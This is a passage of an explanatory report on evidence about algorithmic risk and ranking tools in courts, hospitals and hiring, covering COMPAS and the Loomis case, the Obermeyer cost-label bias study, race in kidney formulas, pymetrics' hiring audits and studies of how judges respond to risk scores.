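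Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. In the original set-up they got almost the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They also tested predictions of arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had on record. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people who got feedback and 60% for people who didn't. People did worse because they expected far too much violence, even after repeated reminders that it was rare.

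The 89% is weak evidence of skill, since predicting no violence for everyone would also have scored 89%. The rankings are better evidence. In a set of cases from a southwestern state, participants read fuller descriptions and got no feedback. Of the offenders who later returned to prison, 58% were in the half that participants rated riskiest, barely better than the 50% expected from random choice. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised placed 74% of them in its riskiest half.

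Together, the two experiments suggest that risk tools beat unaided guesses when the information is messy and the outcome is rare, as is true of much of what courts do. But a few facts and a simple formula may provide most of the benefit, and neither experiment tested judges.

### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis's case led courts to decide whether a judge may use COMPAS at all. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also included the corrections department's warning that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence".

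The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, and that the score rested on group statistics and took his sex into account. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

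The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in July 2016. Bradley, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the answers that went into it, such as the 12 earlier arrests it listed. The court also held that a tool that ignored the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates would misjudge both sexes, and the Broward figures for women support this.

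The court did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry five written cautions:

- The developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
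- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

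In their third caution, the justices cited ProPublica's analysis, which was less than two months old. They added that they could not judge the science. The studies they had conflicted. Reviewers for California's prison system had found little evidence in 2007 that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to, while a 2010 study there found it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

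The restrictions are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison, but may use it to divert a low-risk offender from prison and as one factor in deciding whether someone is safe to supervise in the community. In many cases these are the same decision. Judges also learn from the cautions that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or for whom, which makes the cautions hard to act on.

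The case is relevant to the claim that software is harder to challenge than a person. Loomis could correct a wrong fact about himself, but he could not find out how much each fact counted toward his risk score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

### A hospital programme that predicted cost

Hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial ranking program. Unlike researchers on COMPAS, they had the program's inputs, its scores and the outcome it aimed to predict, together with medical records that showed how ill the patients were.

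The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year, software gave every patient a score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for the care programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

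The developer had left race out of the inputs. The bias came from the training label, which was the cost of a patient's care over the next year. The program was fair when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients cost $35,541 on average and care for white patients cost $34,059.

The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia at the same score.

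Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score because hospitals spend less on Black patients who are equally ill. The gap was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that each condition costs $2,000 a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000, so an accurate prediction of cost gives them the same score, and the Black patient has to be sicker to get the same help.

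All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as problems with transport and childcare, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it describes an ideal, because the simulation used the patients' actual number of illnesses, which a real programme has to predict.

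The team also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
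| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but the share was still far below 46.5%. The change also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which might be a drawback for a hospital that wants to save money.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing data, so the result shows that the bias was fixable but not that any patient got better care.

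The evidence here is stronger than in the COMPAS dispute. Both sides accepted the finding, and researchers identified the cause and removed most of the effect by changing it. Still, the measure of illness itself depends on access to care, because a doctor has to see a patient to record a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the study found. The problem may also be widespread. An actuarial review of the ten most widely used programs of this type measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and the industry applies such programs to about 200 million Americans a year.

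Measuring bias was useful in both cases. Comparing error rates by race exposed the disparity in Broward County, and comparing illness at equal scores exposed the one at the hospital. But what analysts found depended on the measure they chose. The hospital program passed when they compared its scores with cost and failed when they compared them with illness.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

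COMPAS and the hospital programme left race out, but the standard formulas for kidney function included it to improve accuracy, which caused a different problem. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and adjust for age and sex. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people whose kidneys worked equally well, so the developers added a multiplier for Black patients. In a version published in 2009, the multiplier raised the estimate by about 16%.

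A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, and US patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20 or below. If a white patient and a Black patient were the same age and sex and had the same creatinine, the formula might have given both an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient would have qualified at once, but the adjustment would have raised the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so that patient would have had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

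In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that did not include race. The US transplant network later banned the old adjustment for its waiting list, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the adjustment had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 candidates had gained waiting time.

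The new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients on average and slightly overestimates it in everyone else, which can affect drug doses as well as transplants. Those who dropped the multiplier judged that this was better than adjusting a person's result by a racial average that might not fit them. Checking whether race is among the inputs is a poor test for bias, because the hospital program disadvantaged Black patients without using race, while the old kidney formula did so by using it.

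### What judges and doctors would have done alone

None of these records shows what would have happened without the tool. ProPublica's tables link scores to later arrests but omit judges' release decisions, so they cannot show how many of the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants spent longer in jail because of their scores. Without the scores, judges might have detained the same people, or more.

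The trial judge in the Loomis case later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but he was defending his own decision after seeing the score, and people are not reliable judges of what influenced them.

The hospital data come closer to an answer because doctors made the final choice for most patients. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%, so the doctors missed most of the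 possible correction. However, they were choosing among patients whom the software had already ranked. We do not know how they would have chosen from an unranked list, and finding out would require cases that doctors decided without any score.

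## Records of a hiring vendor that tested its models for bias

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not treating men and women alike for software developer and other technical jobs.

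Amazon's hiring software had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", which might refer to a women's college or club. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon edited the software to treat such words as neutral, but gave up on it by early 2017 because nobody could be sure that it would not learn other ways to discriminate. Its results were also almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down, according to Arab News (2018), which carried Dastin's report. The story comes from five unnamed people and includes no measurements, so it shows how a tool can pick up bias but not how often this happens.

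Amazon tried to fix the inputs, but no one can list every word that might indicate a person's sex. A developer can instead check the results, counting how many people a model recommends from each group, and discard the model if the gap is too large. The hiring vendor pymetrics did this with every model before an employer used it, so its records are a good test of whether a company that tries to prevent bias can succeed.

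### How pymetrics built its models

Job applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks, and players can't win or lose them. The model's input never includes a résumé, name or address.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a separate model for each job from three sets of players:

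- **The in group** was usually 50 to 100 of the employer's current staff in that job, whom the employer rated as high performers.
- **The out group** was a sample from the company's database of past players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants.
- **The bias group** was usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.

The software learned to distinguish the in-group's play from the out-group's, so a high score means that an applicant plays like people who already do well at that employer. If managers have mostly hired and praised one kind of person, the software may learn how that kind of person plays.

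Staff used the bias group to guard against this. They searched for the combination of game features that predicted best while passing the four-fifths rule on that group. They tested the final model at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, because a model can pass at one and fail at the other. If no model was both accurate and fair enough, they asked the employer to reconsider its choice of employees. If that failed, they supplied no model.

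The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the standard analysis, a score above 0.5 means "recommend" and a score below it means "do not recommend". Some employers prefer three or five bands.

### The company's analysis and an outside audit

Researchers at pymetrics checked 60 of the models on about 400,000 real applicants from 2019 and 2020. Among the models with enough Black applicants to compare, the impact ratio for Black and white applicants averaged 0.93. The ratio for women and men averaged 0.98. The researchers concluded that building models to avoid unequal results had worked.

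The Black–white ratios varied, however, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a ratio of 0.8 was only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one in ten would have been below 0.8.

Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited pymetrics' process in the summer of 2020. The company funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, which states that they did not alter the methods or results.

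The auditors read the code for seven finished models and had the full data for one of them. The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly, and no model used race, sex or an obvious proxy such as a ZIP code as an input. The auditors also tried to trick the software with manipulated data about the in group, to see, for instance, whether an employer could get a biased model approved by supplying data on employees of only one race. Every attempt failed, because the software either corrected the bias or could not produce a model that passed.

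The auditors found two weak points. First, nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from putting an untested model into use. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors thought this reasonable. Second, the software filled gaps in a player's results with the median for all players, and gaps were more common in some racial groups than in others. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps and found that the model still passed the four-fifths rule.

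Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the company had "passed this audit", subject to stated limits. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how the company retested its models each year on real applicants. They could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

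The audit is good evidence that the company ran the test it described. But the company ran that test on past players for every model in the audit, and the employers' actual applicants might differ from those players.

### The results for each job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of those applicants, which cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto or edit their findings.

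Across all applications combined, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide large gaps within them.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
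|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule against group B, and job 2 fails it against group A, yet the two groups' totals are identical. Group A's high success rate in job 1 doesn't help an applicant from group A who wants job 2.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted a position as having "adverse impact" (the legal term) on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and a gap that large was unlikely to arise by chance.

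| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Extra recommendations at equal rates | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

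The last row shows how many more of each group's applications the models would have recommended if they had recommended that group at the same rate as the most successful racial group in each of those positions. The number is highest for Asian applicants, as HR Dive reported, but only because many more of them applied. For every 100 applications that Black people sent to the positions with adverse impact on them, the models would have recommended about 29 more, compared with about 25 for Asian applicants.

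The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes them as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants.

The summary's example of masking is an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the actual records, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps that could offset those against Black applicants were rare. Most of the masking probably came from dilution. The 11,513 missing recommendations are a large loss in 82 positions but only 7.5% of all applications by Black people, too few to push the pooled ratio below 0.8.

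Averages for each type of work can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with average ratios below 0.8 for Black and Asian applicants.

A low ratio may be due to chance when few people apply. If a model recommends four of five white applicants and three of five Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but recommending one more Black applicant would close the gap. In job 2 of the example above, the gap is more than four times the typical chance variation between groups of 100. The researchers required a gap of at least 1.96 times that variation, the usual standard for statistical significance.

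Testing hundreds of positions also means that some fair models will fail by chance. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the standard of proof so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms, or about four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. Without the correction, the test would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants, or 17.6% of those tested. A regulator investigating one employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test, since the regulator would not be testing hundreds of positions.

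**Race and sex together.** Women overall faced adverse impact in 1.8% of positions, but 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The figure for Black men was 35.4%. The outside audit had excluded these comparisons by both race and sex. Part of the increase may come from the method, because dividing people by both race and sex produces more groups, and the highest rate among many groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few.

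About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the table. Some employers did not let the company ask about race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications, because they left out people of unknown race and positions with too few people of known race. The total is probably an undercount, but the rate of adverse impact could be higher or lower among the people left out than among those included.

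**Job relevance.** The researchers had no information on how well anyone would have done the job. This matters less for adverse impact, because under US law an unequal selection rate can be enough to start an investigation, though it does not prove that the employer broke the law. The records also cannot show whether a different model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates.

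Stanford HAI's summary also says that these tools "increase racial bias", but the data do not establish this, because the study did not compare the models with recruiters judging the same applicants. The nearest comparison comes from the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that the economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is close to the 10.6% for pymetrics, but the two figures measure different things, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally attractive to employers, while the real ones may have differed in ways that mattered for the job.

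### How models that passed the test could fail in use

The researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). Bana told Marketplace that the company tries to eliminate bias but still ends up with it. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for comment.

The auditors' doubt about the bias group suggests one explanation. Imagine a model that recommends 70% of people who answer quickly in the games and 30% of people who answer slowly. If half of the Black players and half of the white players in the bias group are quick, the model recommends 50% of each, a perfect ratio of 1.0. Now suppose that 70% of the job's white applicants are quick but only 30% of its Black applicants are. The same model recommends 58% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72, even though the original test was accurate for the people in it.

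A job's location, pay and advertising all affect who applies, so differences like this are plausible, but no one has shown that they caused the gaps in these records. Bommasani and colleagues could test this by comparing how the applicants and the bias group played, if the company kept records of both.

Retesting on real applicants should catch such failures. The company told its auditors that it did this every year and replaced any model that failed. Bommasani and colleagues do not report what happened to the models they flagged. The company may have replaced some of them later, but only after they had screened people.

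A vendor's pooled result may also falsely reassure an employer. Official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers. Bana told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal risk lies with the hiring firm, not the vendor, although a court is considering claims against another vendor, Workday.

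These models are several years old, and another company bought pymetrics in August 2022. Newer hiring tools often use language models to read résumés or assess interviews, so the pymetrics figures do not apply to them. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* warns that such tools could also produce large disparities, because their general training does not ensure their recommendations match a candidate's likely productivity.

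### Rejection by every employer that uses the vendor

When many employers use the same vendor, the same reason may get a person rejected everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues call this "systemic rejection" and count it when the models don't recommend someone for any of the jobs they applied for.

The records show two ways this can happen. Sometimes companies share a model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score from both, though few applicants did so. More often, the models differ but use the same information, because the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played while ill or distracted, those results would be used in every application they made through the vendor during that time.

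Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers decide separately, so the researchers needed a baseline. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied for, as if each decision were independent. If two jobs each reject half of their applicants, a quarter of the people who apply for both will be rejected twice when the decisions are independent, compared with half when both jobs use the same model.

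The pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, four independent decisions would all be rejections about 3% of the time, but 10% of the people who applied for four positions got no recommendation. Among those who applied for exactly ten, the figure was 4%, which is only about 21 of 522 people. The observed rate was above the rate expected from independent decisions for every number of applications. However, 84% of all applicants applied only once, so this comparison does not apply to them.

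The excess does not by itself show that sharing a vendor caused the rejections. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection from any employer, while the other half are weak and have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline predicts that 2.6% of people who apply for four jobs will be rejected by all four. The true figure would be 6.6%, even if the four employers had no connection to one another, because every employer would be more likely to reject the weak applicants.

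The researchers tried to address this with the 83,000 fictitious applications. They treated résumés with the same name and personal details, apart from the address, as one applicant, and checked how many of these applicants got no replies at all. Of the 318 applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no reply, compared with an expected 33.3%. For applicants with 15 applications, the figures were 1.9% and 1.6%. Overall, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

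Bommasani and colleagues take this to suggest that the excess may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing. There were few weak applicants for every employer to reject, so the results would have been close to the baseline in any case. The data sets also differ in that the fictitious applicants sought entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics applicants came from many countries and applied for jobs up to director level. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of information about applicants' quality affects this finding.

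The researchers also ran a simulation that would be impossible with human recruiters. They had the company score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Each of the 939 people with results received at least 52 recommendations, or about 11% of the models. This suggests that nobody in the sample was unacceptable to the software in general. But a person with the lowest success rate who applied for ten of these jobs at random would still have about a one in three chance of getting no recommendations.

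People don't apply for jobs at random, so the researchers also limited each applicant to models that had screened someone who shared at least one model with that applicant. Applicants would have had to go through 25 models to bring their chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

How much these rejections harm applicants depends on how employers use the recommendations. The study counts "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable for positions that attract an average of 2,404 applications, since recruiters cannot read them all, but the records do not include interviews or job offers. When there are fewer applications, recruiters sometimes choose people the software ranked low. The study cites earlier work in which 18% to 31% of applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist.

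The effect could be larger with a bigger vendor. By May 2023, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from HireVue, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers have no comparable records from other vendors, so they don't know whether HireVue's models also tend to reject the same people.

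## Studies of how people respond to scores

To learn how a score changes decisions, researchers need similar cases that people decided without one. Most of these come from courts, a few from randomised trials and the rest from before the known date when a scoring policy began.

### Two randomised trials

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It turns a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. Race and sex are not inputs. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to convert the scores into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

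Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court employees numbered the cases in order of arrival and provided a PSA printout for the bail hearing only when the number was even. Because chance decided which defendants' scores the court received, the two groups should have been alike in other ways.

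Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Officials who had the scores moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, officials set no cash bail for 45% when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But the share of all defendants arrested again before their case ended was almost the same, at 28% with scores and 27% without. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

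*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision alone, from paper files. They saw the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up, and, in half the cases, the PSA. No lawyer argued for either side. The table compares these 9,855 cases with 1,891 Dane County cases analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

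| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommendation was release without cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Official's decision was release without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In both Dane County and Utah, agreement rose by about six percentage points when officials could see the recommendation. This is good evidence that scores change decisions, though not many. The effect on release differed because Dane County's officials were already more lenient than the recommendations, while Utah's judges were much harsher. Dane County's officials became stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the overall release rate stayed the same. In Utah, moving towards the recommendations meant releasing more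 people. The rate of new arrests within two years was about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of any benefit in Dane County. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely affected what people did. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. Imai and colleagues object to risk scores more generally because a score predicts what a defendant will do if the court does nothing, while the judge needs to know whether bail would make a difference.

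The Dane County trial may understate the effect of scores, because the same officials handled both groups and may have applied what they learned from the scores to cases without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how judges' biases could distort its estimates. The trial is also a weak test of racial effects. With 1,891 cases split evenly between two racial groups, the gap in their cash bail rates could change by nearly eight percentage points through chance alone, so a smaller real change could go unnoticed.

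### Scores, recommendations and blame

Judges usually receive a risk score and a recommendation together, but judges in Kentucky first received only a program's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in the months before June 2011, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. A new state law then recommended no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The method of calculating the ratings stayed the same.

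Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants rated low or moderate risk with those rated high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% in the low and moderate group. Some of this increase came from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the ratings, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

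As a further check, Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A "low" rating gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. The main threat to the study is that something else in June 2011 might have affected lower-risk defendants differently from high-risk ones. For example, Albright had to adjust for changes in arrest practices during the period.

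Albright's explanation is that judges lean towards caution because everyone can see the mistake when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have done nothing wrong. A recommendation to release reduces this pressure because the legislature shares the blame if things go wrong. The pattern fits this account, but Albright did not measure judges' motives, and some may have just taken the recommendation as an instruction. Edenberg and Wood worried that organisations could use an algorithm to deflect responsibility for harm, and in Kentucky the same deflection may have made judges more lenient.

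On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from using almost no risk scores to scoring about 80% of the people it booked into jail. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked shortly before that date with people booked shortly after it. Release without a financial bond rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share of people held in jail for more than two days fell by about 3 points. Violent offending before trial did not rise. Non-violent offending may have risen slightly, but the increase disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

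The comparison is persuasive because the county did not announce the date, so defendants could hardly have planned around it. But the county had just trained its judges and staff, and that training, or anything else that changed at the same time, could have caused the difference. Sloan and colleagues ran the same calculation for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened, and about 4% showed a fall in detention at least as large. The effect on bonds lasted only about two months, perhaps because the judges paid attention just after their training and then returned to their old habits.

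Fading may help explain why the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, despite the jump that Albright measured. The two findings also concern different outcomes. When a judge stops setting money bail for someone who could have paid it, the decision changes but the number of people in jail does not.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

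Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Two studies of the policy seem to contradict each other. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, drug offenders were 16% more likely to avoid incarceration, fraud offenders 11% and larceny offenders 6%. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average.

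In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the policy did not reduce incarceration, but this result depends on a different comparison from Ho's. When they first compared people with scores close to the cut-off, they found results similar to Ho's. Offenders just below the cut-off, who got the lenient recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it.

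They then compared sentences from two years before the policy with sentences from two years after it, using defendants who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over time. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, but sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a lenient recommendation as a reason to be harsh, although the state had not asked them to. Comparing people on either side of a cut-off cannot reveal this harsher sentencing, because it measures only the difference between the two groups. If ten more low-risk people go free and ten more high-risk people go to jail, that difference grows but the total number jailed stays the same.

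Judges followed the tool's recommendation for leniency in only 44% of cases. One Virginia judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". The policy's influence declined over time, and there was no reliable sign that it reduced reoffending.

Ho draws a more favourable conclusion about safety. About 14% of people reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when judges jailed them despite the recommendation. This is weak evidence that following the tool prevents crime, because judges may have jailed people they had other reasons to think dangerous, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence.

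White offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Past imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac nevertheless found no evidence that the policy widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, apparently because judges already sentenced Black offenders more harshly before they had scores. The estimate is imprecise, however, and a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black offenders remains possible.

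In the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, however, the policy lengthened Black offenders' sentences by about 17% relative to white offenders'. It also raised their chance of incarceration by about four percentage points relative to white offenders', though this result met only a looser standard of statistical significance. This is some of the most direct evidence that using scores can widen a gap. But Stevenson and Doleac describe the analysis as exploratory, and they had to rely on rough estimates of how responsive each judge was.

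Both studies suggest that judges applied the tool unequally, but they disagree about which offenders were affected. Ho found that when the tool recommended leniency, judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely to get an alternative punishment than similar white offenders and received jail terms about a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in that group, but found that judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare high-risk Black offenders jail than high-risk white offenders with similar scores. According to both studies, part of the disparity came from judges departing from the score, so removing all bias from the formula would not have removed that part.

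Judges' discretion helped young offenders. The formula added 13 points for being under 30 and nine for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they often overruled these scores. After the policy began, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

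Virginia also introduced scores for sex offenders, and used them only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. But for people convicted of rape, the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection from public anger if they were lenient, which is similar to Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results.

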